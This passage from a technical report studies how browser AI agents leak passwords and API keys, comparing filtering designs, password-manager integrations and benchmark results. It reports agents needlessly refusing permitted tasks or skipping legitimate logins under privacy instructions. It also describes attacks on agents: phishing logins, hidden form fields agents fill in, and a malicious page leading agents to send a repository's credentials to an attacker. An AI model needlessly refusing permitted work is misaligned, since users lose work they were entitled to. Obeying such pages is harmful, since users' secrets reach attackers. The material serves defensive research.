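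Even if the agent captures nothing during a takeover, the user has to submit the form before returning control. Otherwise the next snapshot could contain everything in the form, as on Dana's original login page. 1Password avoids this mistake by submitting the form itself.

### Other agents since October 2026

On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the service to more companies' products, including Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots, and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot. Browser Use and Browserbase are also partners. Browserbase had offered an earlier version to 1Password's customers since October 2025.

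When these connections were announced, 1Password listed only Muse and Grok Bot as "rolling out over the coming days" and offered a waiting list for the others. Dots followed on 2 December, according to Xcelcor. Dots can use a login from 1Password, ChatGPT's own password manager or the one on the user's phone.

1Password gives less detail for these agents than for Claude about the time when the password is in the form. According to its product page, 1Password removes the credential once the website accepts the login, so that the agent can't read it afterwards. The page doesn't cover whether the agent stops reading while the password is in the form, or what happens if the login fails. The number of approvals can also differ between agents. Other agents with a 1Password connection therefore may not work as Claude does.

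### What these logins cost

1Password for Claude has no standing approvals, so the user has to be available to approve each new agent session. If Dana scheduled the invoice download for three in the morning, Claude would wait at the login page until Dana approved the request. Secret substitution would let the task run unattended.

1Password for Claude requires a Mac, the desktop apps of both companies and both browser extensions. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the integration as a beta for paid plans. If a company uses the business versions of both products, an administrator must allow the integration in each.

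1Password for Claude fills in usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but it does not support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. Buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may also fail. 1Password can supply Dana's one-time code if it generates the code itself, but the documentation doesn't describe a way to fetch one from a text message.

OpenAI's sign-in form does not need a password manager, but websites can block the cloud browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports mixed results from the day after the launch. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites refused the login, and on others the takeover screen froze or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, a simple login worked the first time, but Apple's affiliate site required the reviewer to take over and solve several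 CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors. This was one person's experience, and OpenAI may have fixed some of these faults since.

Using a password manager also means trusting another company. On 19 November 2026, 1Password (2026) began investigating a break-in through an employee's account on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The attacker copied source code and pushed malicious code to 1Password's servers, which let them download some customers' names and email addresses. 1Password reports that the attacker did not reach any of the vaults that store customers' encrypted passwords.

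The company also reports that its apps and browser extensions were unaffected. For agent logins, this matters as much as the safety of the vaults, because the extension handles the unencrypted password when it fills in a page. An attacker who altered the extension could steal passwords without breaking the vault's encryption.

### The signed-in session

1Password withdraws Claude's access to the saved login when the task ends, but this does not log Dana out of the billing site. The browser keeps a session cookie, and Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to get into an account without the password or second factor.

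In OpenAI's cloud browser, the cookie stays on OpenAI's computer after the user shuts down their own. To sign the agent out, the user has to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

1Password explicitly leaves the agent's behaviour after login to the agent's maker. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before making a payment or booking. Anthropic tests whether injected text can take control of Claude. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the initial evaluation succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without additional safeguards. But Anthropic first developed that evaluation for the product's pilot, so the result is weak evidence about newer attacks. Anthropic also writes in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* that its safeguards cannot eliminate the risk.

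An open session can also expose other credentials. If Dana had signed the agent in to an email account through 1Password, the email password would have stayed hidden, but an attacker could still have made the agent fetch a login code from the inbox, as in the attack on Comet.

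## Experiments on what filtering costs in completed tasks

A filter that hides a password can stop an agent from finishing its task. On Dana's page, the agent needs to know that the password field is filled in before it clicks "Sign in". Whether it can tell depends on what the filter puts in place of Tern-Quay-58.

### Four ways to hide a filled password field

A filter can delete the field from the snapshot, show it as empty, show bullets, or show a fixed marker such as "filled":

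| Design | What the model receives | What the agent can no longer do | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the element | No line for e3 | Fill, clear or click the field | Waits for a password page that never comes |
| Show an empty value | textbox "Password" | Tell a full field from an empty one | Types the password again |
| Show bullets | textbox "Password": •••••••••••• | Check the characters | Copies the bullets as if they were the password |
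| Show a fixed marker | textbox "Password": [filled] | Check the characters or the length | Takes the marker for text that someone typed |

These mistakes are predictions from how an agent's loop works. The experiments described below did not compare the four designs.

The empty value is probably the worst choice, because an agent that checks its work will conclude that the typing failed and try again. This only wastes steps if the typing command replaces the field's contents, but if the command appends to them, the field will contain Tern-Quay-58Tern-Quay-58 and the login will fail. After several failures, the site may lock the account.

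If Dana typed the password by hand, the agent may have no placeholder to retype. It might then ask Dana for the password, and if Dana put it in the chat, the filter would have caused a leak.

Deleting the password field from the snapshot does no harm if the field is already filled in and the login works. But if the site rejects the password, the agent can't clear the field because it has no identifier for it. The agent may also think the page asks only for a username, since many sites ask for the password on the next page.

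Bullets let the agent notice if it has entered a password twice, because a 12-character password would show as 24 bullets. However, some sites use bullets as placeholder text in empty password fields, and these fields will look filled in if the snapshot includes placeholder text.

A fixed marker hides the length, so the agent would miss the double entry. It might also clear the field after misreading the marker "filled" as text typed by mistake. The software can avoid this by putting the marker in a separate attribute, much as Chromium's format keeps its redaction decisions apart from the text. The software also has to check that the field is filled before adding the marker, or the agent may submit an empty form.

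Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason in *GUIGuard* for covering private information in screenshots with black rectangles. When a mask is obvious, the agent can tell that something is there and adjust its actions.

Replacing the password with bullets or a marker should have very little effect on whether an agent completes an ordinary login. People already log in while seeing only dots, and so do agents that work from screenshots alone.

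### Tasks that need the hidden value

Some tasks can fail under all four designs because the agent needs the value itself:

- **Copying a new API key.** If the site shows the key in a password field, field masking hides it from the agent. The agent may still succeed if the page has a "Copy" button and the tool can paste, because then the model does not have to read the key.
- **Finding a typing mistake.** If Dana asks why the login fails, the agent cannot see a stray space or a wrong capital letter.
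- **Entering part of a password.** Some banks ask for only certain characters, such as the third and the seventh. A placeholder that stands for the whole password doesn't help.
- **Passing on a code.** A filter that hides one-time codes in emails also stops an agent from entering a code when the user wants it to.

Yuan and Li (2026), in *PrivacyGuard*, tested tasks of this kind on Android, using phone numbers and addresses instead of passwords. They wrote ten tasks that each required a protected value, and two models attempted every task three times. Erasing the value scored zero by definition, because the agent then had nothing to submit.

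Placeholders made some of these tasks possible. With a simple version that recognised only identical text, a Qwen model completed 8 of 30 runs and a Gemini model completed 7. The full PrivacyGuard system also links different forms of the same address and can fill in just part of it, such as the city. It raised the totals to 17 and 20.

Most of the improvement came from the 18 runs per model that needed only part of an address. The simple placeholders failed on all of them, while PrivacyGuard succeeded on 6 with Qwen and 12 with Gemini. On the other 12 runs per model, the simple placeholders succeeded 8 times with Qwen and 7 with Gemini, and PrivacyGuard succeeded 11 times with Qwen and 8 with Gemini. A login normally needs the whole password, so it is more like these 12 runs, where both methods still failed some of the time.

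Software can also provide a fallback for when a mask blocks the task. The system in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces untrusted page text with labelled placeholders to prevent prompt injection. In tests on a code-hosting site, an agent close to its limit of 120 steps could declare the task unsolvable and trigger a fallback. If the mask hides a password, the fallback could be to hand the page to the user.

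### AgentDAM: asking the agent to use less data

AgentDAM, a benchmark from Zharmagambetov and colleagues, measures both completed tasks and leaks. Its 246 tasks run on working copies of three kinds of website: 84 on a shop, 114 on a forum and 48 on a code-hosting site. Tasks include writing a forum post, contacting the shop and adding a member to a project.

With each task, the agent receives a made-up chat, email or note that contains the information it needs and private facts it doesn't. In one example, two colleagues discuss a code change and also mention that one of them will be away. The agent should approve the change without mentioning the absence.

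AgentDAM uses a program to check whether the site ends up in the right state, and a second model, GPT-4o, to check each of the agent's actions for the irrelevant private facts. It therefore measures what the agent reveals to a site. A snapshot filter changes what the model receives, which AgentDAM does not measure.

The main countermeasure is a longer system prompt. It tells the agent to use as little private data as possible and shows worked examples. The table gives the results before and after Zharmagambetov and colleagues added it:

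| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% → 41.5% | 36.2% → 8.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.1% → 32.1% | 45.9% → 17.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% → 42.3% | 25.2% → 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.3% → 29.7% | 11.8% → 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% → 38.6% | 11.8% → 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% → 30.9% | 9.8% → 6.5% |

For every model, leakage fell and task completion dropped by between 1.6 and 5.7 percentage points. Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent refused needlessly, for example by declining to comment on a post. A snapshot filter would not cause refusals in this way, because the model doesn't have to judge what is private.

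Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tested a method closer to a filter, in which GPT-4o removed unnecessary information from the chat or email before the agent started. With screenshots on, the GPT-4o agent then completed 42.7% of the tasks instead of 45.5%, or about seven fewer, and its leakage rate fell to 14.2%. The prompt prevented more leaks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about ten. The GPT-4o filter edited the documents supplied by the user and left the web pages alone, so this result is weak evidence of how filtering a snapshot would affect task completion.

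Browser-use's July 2026 documentation recommends turning screenshots off, and the same experiments give a rough estimate of how that affects task completion. Without the countermeasure, GPT-4o completed 43.5% of the tasks from the accessibility tree alone and 45.5% with labelled screenshots added. Adding screenshots raised the completion rate by 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, but lowered it by 1.2 for Llama 3.2.

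All of these models date from 2024 and failed more than half of the tasks even without a countermeasure. Current agents are much more capable, so the percentages are out of date. AgentDAM's eight task types also don't include logging in.

### Black masks on phone screens

Wang and colleagues measured a far larger loss. They ran an agent on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks in working apps. One model, Qwen3-VL, looked for private information in each screenshot, and black rectangles covered what it found. Gemini 3 Pro planned each step from the masked image, and a third model, UI-Ins, carried out the actions.

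| Information that the software masked | Share of information masked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.6% |
| High-risk | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| High- and medium-risk | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| All private information | 48.0% | 3.3% |
| All except what the task needed | 25.5% | 8.1% |

Masking just 3% of the information lowered the agent's task completion rate by 14 percentage points. Passwords presumably count as high-risk, but Wang and colleagues report no separate result for them.

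The last row is surprising because leaving the information that the task needed visible should have kept most tasks possible. Wang and colleagues mainly attribute this to the detector, which missed some private items and covered harmless ones that the agent needed. In their detection tests, the best model found an item and labelled it fully correctly in only 13.3% of cases on Android and 1.4% on PCs.

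Small errors also add up over a task. In a separate test on recorded screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro's plans stayed close to its unmasked plans, with an average score of 3.35 out of 4. That test supplied the next recorded screenshot whatever the model had planned, so one mistake could not spoil the following steps. On a live phone it can. If masking causes a fatal mistake in a share e of the steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that a task of n steps avoids all such mistakes is

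(1 − e)ⁿ

The web sessions recorded for *PrivWeb* had about 19 steps per task. If each step had a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, about 38% of such tasks (0.95¹⁹) would avoid one. A password mask usually affects only the one or two steps on the login page, so at the same error rate, between 90% and 95% of tasks would avoid a fatal mistake.

Masks on an image can also hide the element the agent has to tap. A later version of *GUIGuard* tests this on 970 Android screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right place to tap in 97.9% of the original images and 77.5% of those with black masks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 96.5% to 70.6%. A text snapshot avoids this problem if the filter removes only a field's value, because the field keeps its name and identifier.

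The style of the mask made little difference to the plans. Across seven models, average scores for black masks, pixelation, random blocks and replacement text all lay between 2.48 and 2.62 out of 4. Replacement text scored lowest, but Wang and colleagues suspect the scoring model unfairly treated the new text as a change of plan. These results cover many kinds of private information in images, so they don't show whether bullets or a marker would work better in a password field.

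### Erasing or replacing personal data

Yuan and Li found much smaller losses on AndroidLab, another set of phone tasks. Their software hides names, phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses and similar details in the instruction and the screenshots. They compared it with an older placeholder system from Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents*. Each model attempted the same 138 tasks:

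| Model | No protection | PrivacyGuard | Zhao and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 60.9% | 63.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.8% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.7% | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 42.0% | 38.4% |

With PrivacyGuard, success ranged from 3.6 points below the unprotected result to 2.2 points above it. The gains are probably due to chance, since hiding an address is unlikely to make a task easier.

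Erasing the values without a placeholder lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's completion rate to 50.0%, or eight fewer tasks than with no protection. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost only one task and completed 60.1%. Placeholders did better than erasing by 6.5 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +14.5) and 2.9 points for Gemini (−2.9 to +8.7). Both intervals include zero, so 138 tasks were too few to establish that placeholders help on ordinary tasks. The evidence is stronger for tasks that cannot succeed without the hidden value.

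Yuan and Li also asked two models questions about the buttons and menus in a separate set of screenshots. After the software erased the private values, the models answered 91.6% and 99.4% of the questions correctly, slightly more than with the original images. This test is perhaps the closest to an ordinary login, in which the agent has to find the right controls but doesn't need to read the password.

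The contrast with *GUIGuard* probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues used different tasks and models and masked a wider range of content. PrivacyGuard also finds private details with rules tailored to each type. When it received the same recognised text as its competitors, about 91% of the items it flagged in one set of real screenshots were private. How much filtering reduces task completion therefore seems to depend heavily on how much harmless content it removes along with the private data.

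Two other phone systems try to send the model only what the task needs. In *CORE*, a model on the phone selects the relevant parts of the screen for a stronger model in the cloud. This cuts the content sent by up to 55.6%, with task success "slightly below" that of agents that send everything. *CAPED* (2026) describes a system that identifies the information a task requires and hides the rest. Either approach could leave out a filled password, since the agent only needs to know that the field is filled.

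### The cost in time

Detecting personal data also slows the agent down. *PrivWeb* uses a language model on the user's computer to find private information in each page. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, took 6.4 seconds per page and classified 75.4% of the private items correctly on average. At that speed, a 19-step task would take about two minutes longer. A smaller model took 4.1 seconds per page but classified only 58.9% of the items correctly.

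In a study with 14 people, *PrivWeb* users' ratings of their effort and task success did not differ significantly from those of people using a version without notices or controls. These were self-reported ratings from a small sample, not counts of completed tasks.

PrivacyGuard added about 1.4 seconds per screenshot on a 2022 phone, most of it spent recognising the text in the image. A delay of a few seconds matters little for most tasks, but Dana's one-time code could expire if the agent needed several steps before submitting the form. Field masking avoids most of the delay, because checking a field's type takes almost no time.

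### A test for password fields

These studies deal with names, addresses, messages and other personal data, which agents often need to read, and none of them tests password fields on their own. An experiment on passwords would keep the model, sites and tasks the same and change only the password line in the snapshot, comparing the unfiltered value with each of the four designs.

The sites could be private copies like AgentDAM's, with invented accounts that the researchers reset after every run. The password would already be in the field in half of the tasks, and the agent would enter it with a placeholder in the rest. Some runs should begin with a wrong password, because a design that works in a smooth login may still leave the agent unable to recover from an error. Tasks that need the hidden value, such as copying an API key, should form a separate group. Otherwise, a few impossible tasks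 could make it look as if masking reduces task completion for every login.

The researchers should also run each design with and without screenshots. A screenshot shows dots in a filled password field, so the agent could see that the field is filled even when the text snapshot shows it as empty. Besides completed tasks, they should count repeated typing, failed logins, extra steps and requests for the user's password.

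The experiment would need many more tasks than the phone studies used. If two designs produce different outcomes in a share d of n independent pairs of runs, and the true difference in success is small, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(d / n)

In Yuan and Li's comparison of erasing and placeholders with Qwen3.7-Plus, the outcome differed in 31 of 138 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Password masking would probably change fewer outcomes. If the outcome differed in one pair in ten, a test with 1,000 pairs would have a margin of about 2 points.

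## Experiments on what still leaks when the snapshot is clean

Even a filter that removed every secret from snapshots would close only one of the four routes by which credentials leak. A password could still reach the model through the user's prompt or a tool's printed output, and the agent could still send it to the wrong site. Researchers have tested these routes in separate experiments, and we can infer from each experiment whether a filter would have changed the result.

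### CredLeakBench: logging in on the wrong page

*CredLeakBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether agents submit credentials to phishing pages, which imitate a real service to collect logins. The benchmark's 15 services are fictional, and the pages run in a local simulator. Each phishing case has a matching legitimate case, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The simulator records what the agent submits and counts a leak if the submission contains any of the made-up account data.

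In the directed setting (512 cases), the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in. In the autonomous setting (256 cases), the agent holds the details of all the user's accounts and sorts an inbox, and the user never asks it to log in. The table shows how often each model leaked, and how often it submitted nothing on a legitimate page:

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: legitimate logins not attempted | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: legitimate logins not attempted |
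|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked credentials in both settings. Leak rates were lower in the autonomous setting partly because the agents did less, although not logging in is a defensible choice when the user only asked for a sorted inbox. Some phishing pages asked for more information after the login, and agents that had submitted the password then also filled in identity and financial details.

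Each phishing case carries one of eight warning signs. Opus 4.8's leak rate in the directed setting depended heavily on which one:

| Warning sign | Opus 4.8 leaked | Would a check of the hostname catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Official host, but unencrypted (plain HTTP) | 90.6% | No |
| Right name, wrong suffix | 43.8% | Yes |
| IP address instead of a name | 34.4% | Yes |
| Host belongs to a different service | 25.0% | Yes |
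| Service's name placed under an unrelated domain | 21.9% | Yes |
| Look-alike characters | 15.6% | Yes |
| One-letter misspelling | 9.4% | Yes |
| Official host with a certificate warning | 9.4% | No |

Opus 4.8 usually noticed a misspelled domain but almost never objected to plain HTTP. *CredLeakBench* counts entering a password in either case as a leak. On a misspelled domain, the password goes to whoever runs the fake site, while over plain HTTP it goes to the right host but others on the network may be able to read it.

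### Telling the model to check

The most effective instruction in the directed setting included the official domain and told the agent to compare the site's domain with it before entering credentials. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of legitimate logins it did not attempt fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. General advice to act safely lowered the leak rate only to 70.3%.

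With the same instruction, Opus 4.8 leaked in 12.0% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 12.5%. Since 12.5% of the cases used plain HTTP, these two models may have leaked almost only in those cases, where an agent that compares only domain names would find a match. Llama-3.1-8B still leaked in 71.9% of cases, so the instruction is no substitute for a software check.

In a separate benchmark, 1Password gave models a 1,200-word guide to recognising threats, and critical failures fell from 65 to 2. The guide was far longer than the two sentences of general advice in *CredLeakBench*, which may explain why it helped more. 1Password sells a password manager, so it benefits from evidence that agents mishandle credentials.

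A cautious user also reduces leaks, but the model then skips some legitimate logins. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to vet the link first instead of making a neutral request, leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, and the share of legitimate logins the model did not attempt rose from zero to 46.9%.

The benchmark's third setting tests what happens after an agent spots a fake link. The user has a real bill or account problem, and the agent can find the official address in the account record or the official domain in an older email. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in at the real site without a leak in 27.7% of the 672 cases where this was possible. Opus 4.8 never leaked in those cases but never reached the real site. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases when the record contained the full address and 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an email. This difference favours tools such as agent-browser,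 whose stored login opens the saved address itself.

### What a placeholder tied to a domain would change

Masking would not have prevented these leaks, because the login forms were empty when the agents reached them and the agents already had the credentials from their instructions or the account records. The leaks followed the fourth route, in which the agent itself sends a secret to the wrong place, after the model received the secret through the prompt.

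An ordinary placeholder would not have helped much either, because the software would still have typed the real password into the fake page. With a placeholder tied to a domain, as in browser-use, the software checks the page's domain before typing the password.

The results for each warning sign give a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose the software had held all the account data behind placeholders tied to the official hostname, and the agents had otherwise behaved the same way. Only the plain HTTP and certificate-warning cases could then have leaked. The eight signs are equally common, so Opus 4.8's leak rate would have been

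(90.6% + 9.4%) / 8 = 12.5%

instead of 31.2%. If the software had also insisted on HTTPS, only the certificate warnings would have remained, and the rate would have been about 1.2%. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 20.3% and then 10.2%, down from 76.7%. A browser normally stops at a certificate warning before it shows the page, so the remaining cases depend on whether the agent clicks past it.

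Checking for HTTPS matters almost as much as checking the hostname. The browser-use library requires HTTPS by default for secrets tied to a domain. Browser Use's hosted service takes bare hostnames, and the company does not specify whether the service would type a secret into an unencrypted page. Each hostname also covers all its subdomains, which is risky if the site lets customers publish pages on them.

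Tying secrets to domains can also block legitimate logins, for example when a site sends users to another company's sign-in page. To prevent this, the developer has to list every domain used in the login. *CredLeakBench* did not test placeholders tied to domains, so it does not show how often this would happen.

Handling login outside the model would have had a similar effect if it included a check of the address, as 1Password does. However, 1Password's security page does not cover plain HTTP.

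### SPIDES: hidden logins and controlled destinations

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested a related design with a modified version of Playwright. Websites label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. The software hides untrusted text, private text and the user's login details behind variables, and marks each login for one site. The model can use a variable without reading its contents. The software always blocks the two Playwright tools that run code, because a model could use them to read a masked field.

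The test used 28 linked websites, with 56 legitimate tasks and 56 attacks. Zverev and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker dictates the model's output once the model reads untrusted text. No attack succeeded with any of the five models, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the legitimate tasks.

Hiding the credentials sometimes raised the completion rate. The provider's safety filters had blocked some unprotected runs of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 because the attachments contained credentials or phishing messages. Hiding the credentials prevented some of these blocks, and Opus 5.5 completed more tasks than without protection.

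However, the rule for typing text is looser than a simple domain restriction. The software permits it if

no untrusted content influenced the action OR the destination may read the secret

If Dana pasted a look-alike link into the prompt, the link would count as trusted because it came from the user. If the agent could then fill in the form without revealing the page's hidden text, the first condition would hold and the password could go to the fake site. A placeholder that only the billing site may receive would not work on the fake site, because the software would check only the second condition.

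The design also requires website operators to label their pages, and users had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task. The experiment assumed that users always recognise an unsafe request, but real users sometimes miss one.

### Agent skills: secrets in printed output

The study of agent skills by Chen and colleagues concerns the third route, logs and printed output. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a marketplace, used automated searches to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates, and ran those in isolated containers with fake credentials. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

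Of these, 437 skills leaked by accident and 83 were malicious. Of the 1,708 issues, 1,371 were accidental and 337 were malicious. The often-quoted 73.5% for debug logging is its share of the accidental issues (1,007 of 1,371), which is 59% of all issues.

In one example, a skill for Google's office services printed the tokens that gave it access to the user's account. The agent's software passed this output to the model, so a later question could retrieve them.

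A snapshot filter would not have prevented any of these leaks, because the printed text never passes through a snapshot. The same kind of filter could work if the software applied it to all tool output, and Chen and colleagues recommend removing recognisable credentials before the output reaches the model. Exact matching would miss the Google tokens because nobody can list them beforehand, so the filter would have to recognise their format, as gstack's Browse does for some saved data.

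Tying a secret to a domain would not help either, because a print statement does not type anything into a website. Logging in outside the model would help only where the skill no longer had to handle a password itself, but many skills need API keys to run.

In 107 skills, developers had written credentials directly into the code. Removing the credentials did not undo the exposure, because they remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. The owners of these credentials have to replace them instead.

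### Fields the user cannot see

In an attack called Ghost Field Exfiltration, a web page shows the user a short form but hides extra fields that the agent can still read. The agent fills in all the fields and submits the form. The page contains no instructions to the agent, so a defence that looks for prompt injection has nothing to detect.

dos Santos, Terada and colleagues, in *AI, Fill This Form*, tested this with Anthropic's browser extension. They built 100 pages, each with a visible email field and a submit button, and ran three Claude models on all of them. The extension was in a mode that does not ask the user before acting. The table shows how often a model filled in and sent all the hidden fields:

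| Hidden fields asked for | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user lives or is | 40% | 45% | 80% |
| Details of the user's work | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Details that identify the user | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| API keys and similar secrets | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Cryptocurrency keys and similar data | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All pages | 19% | 27% | 64% |

The two stronger models appear to have recognised API keys as sensitive but not to have recognised the trick, since they still sent names and addresses through the same kind of hidden field. The zeros also come from only 20 pages each. A model that leaked on 13% of such pages would still show no full leak in 20 pages about 6% of the time. The experiment had no separate category for website passwords, and all three models are older than those in *SPIDES*.

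How the user supplied the data made a large difference to how often the models leaked it. When the user pasted it into the chat, Sonnet 4.6 leaked everything in 45% of tests and Opus 4.6 in 39%. When the models had to read it from a document or a linked page, the rate was below 12% for both. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that the models treat pasted data as already approved for the form.

The leaked data comes from the prompt or another document and reaches the wrong recipient by the fourth route. Masking the contents of the malicious form would not prevent this, because its fields are empty until the agent fills them. Leaving invisible fields out of the snapshot would help more, but some hidden fields still count as rendered, so a tool would have to test what a person can see. Dos Santos and colleagues propose a check before submission that flags fields in the DOM that are not visible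 on the page. agent-browser already makes a similar check before it fills in a stored login.

A placeholder tied to another site would protect a password or an API key, and logging in outside the model would keep a password from the agent. Neither normally protects a home address, which people give to many sites.

### LayerX's test: a secret in ordinary text

LayerX tested six AI browsing tools (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension) by presenting each agent with a game on a malicious page. The last step led the agent to copy login credentials from a code repository where the user was signed in, and all six passed the credentials on. LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and the test became public in June 2026.

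According to LayerX, as reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and the other three vendors did not reply. LayerX sells protection for AI browsers and has been acquired by the security company Akamai, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It also does not report how many attempts it made, so its test shows that the attack can work but gives little indication of how often it does.

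This leak combines the second and fourth routes because the agent read the secret on a page and then sent it to an attacker. Field masking would not have hidden the credentials, which were plain text in a file. Secret substitution would have replaced them if the developer had listed them, but the placeholders would have had to be tied to the right domain to keep the real values out of the attacker's form.

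Handling login outside the model would not have helped, since the user was already signed in. LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading from a logged-in account and that users be able to limit what an agent may access. Either measure could have stopped the agent before the credentials entered its context.

### Which defence works on which route

| Route | Snapshot filtering | Placeholder tied to a domain | Login outside the model |
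|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | No effect | Keeps listed secrets out of the prompt | Keeps the password out of the prompt |
| The page | Hides password fields or listed secrets | Hides listed secrets if the tool also filters page text | Protects the password during login, but not other secrets on the page |
| Logs and printed output | Helps only if the filter also covers this output | Helps only if the output contains the placeholder, not the value | Helps with passwords the tool no longer handles, but not with API keys |
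| The agent sends a secret to the wrong site | No effect | Blocks listed secrets at other addresses | Blocks saved logins at other addresses if the tool checks them |

A domain check also has to cover every way of sending data. If the model has read a secret as ordinary text, it can type the characters, and a check that applies only to placeholders will not detect them. The software would then have to compare all outgoing text with the listed secrets, or track where the text came from, as Zverev and colleagues do.

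## Why the defaults differ

A filter protects nobody until someone turns it on, and the tools differ in what they hide before anyone changes a setting:

| Case | Hidden without any setup | What can be switched on | Screenshots | What the maker promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree in WebKit (code from 2023) | Passwords, shown as bullets, and obscured autofilled text | Stronger redaction of autofilled fields, for debugging | Not part of the tree | No promise about agents, but Apple fixed a leak as a security flaw |
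| Playwright MCP (November 2026) | No passwords or codes | Removal of listed secrets | Unmasked, but the developer can omit them | "a convenience, not a security boundary" |
| browser-use 1.0 (Browser Use, December 2026) | Nothing on the page | Removal of listed secrets and their common encodings | Unmasked | "This is not a sandbox" |
| gstack's Browse (0.3.1) | Typed text, new cookie values, passwords in `forms` | No option described | Unclear | No general promise |
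| agent-browser (November 2026) | Probably passwords, if Chrome supplies bullets | Stored logins, limits on sites and actions | Unclear | Protections stay optional |
| Gemini in Chrome (code from December 2025 to June 2026) | Current and former password fields | Removal of payment fields, which Google controls | Masking of payment fields proposed, outcome unclear | No "direct access to stored passwords" |
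| 1Password for Claude (July 2026) | Nothing until the user connects the apps | Login outside the model | Claude stops reading the page during the login | Passwords and one-time codes never enter the model |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser (November 2026) | Credentials typed into the sign-in form | User takeover | Unclear during a takeover | ChatGPT does not store the credentials |

So filtering is not off everywhere, although Playwright MCP and browser-use leave it to the developer.

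There are seven plausible reasons for leaving filtering off, and the evidence for them varies:

| Reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Testing tools need true field values | Visible in Playwright's code; stated for another testing tool, but only about harmless values |
| A framework cannot know which strings are secret | Stated by the author of a traffic recorder; inferred for browser agents |
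| Field types are an unreliable sign of sensitivity | The problem is visible in browser code; its effect on defaults is inferred |
| Text filters leave images and scripts open | Makers state the gaps; their effect on defaults is inferred |
| Users may mistake a partial filter for a security boundary | Makers state the warning; its effect on defaults is inferred |
| Changed output breaks existing users | Stated by agent-browser's developers |
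| Security is the developer's responsibility | Stated in several tools' documentation, as advice |

Only agent-browser's developers directly explain their default. The 2024 change that added field values to Playwright's snapshots has a title and tests but no explanation, so any account of Microsoft's motives is partly guesswork.

### Real values in testing tools

Playwright's form tests depend on real field values. Block, a payments company, gives a similar reason in *web fillSecret*, part of the documentation for its testing tool Trailblaze. It advises developers to use the ordinary typing command for nonsensitive values, because the recording the model reads is "more useful when the value is visible".

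But Block makes the opposite choice for passwords, tokens and one-time codes. Trailblaze has a separate command for these that never logs the value. Only scripts that load the secret from a trusted source should use this command. Block's argument therefore applies to a search term or a product name, not to a secret such as Tern-Quay-58. The documentation covers logging but not whether the next description of the page would show the filled field.

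Cypress, another testing tool, now hides credentials by default in Test Replay, a feature that records test runs so that developers can later find out why a test failed. Since August 2026, Cypress has removed credential-like values from the recorded network traffic before the recording leaves the developer's machine (Noonan, 2026, *Test Replay now redacts sensitive network data before upload*). Developers still see each request's timing, status code and structure, with "(redacted)" in place of each removed value, and can turn redaction off for individual projects.

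Noonan addresses teams that had turned Test Replay off because of what their network logs contained. The unfiltered default had made the tool less useful to them for testing. They had reason to be careful, because everyone with access to a project can see its recordings, and any Cypress Cloud user can see a public project's recordings.

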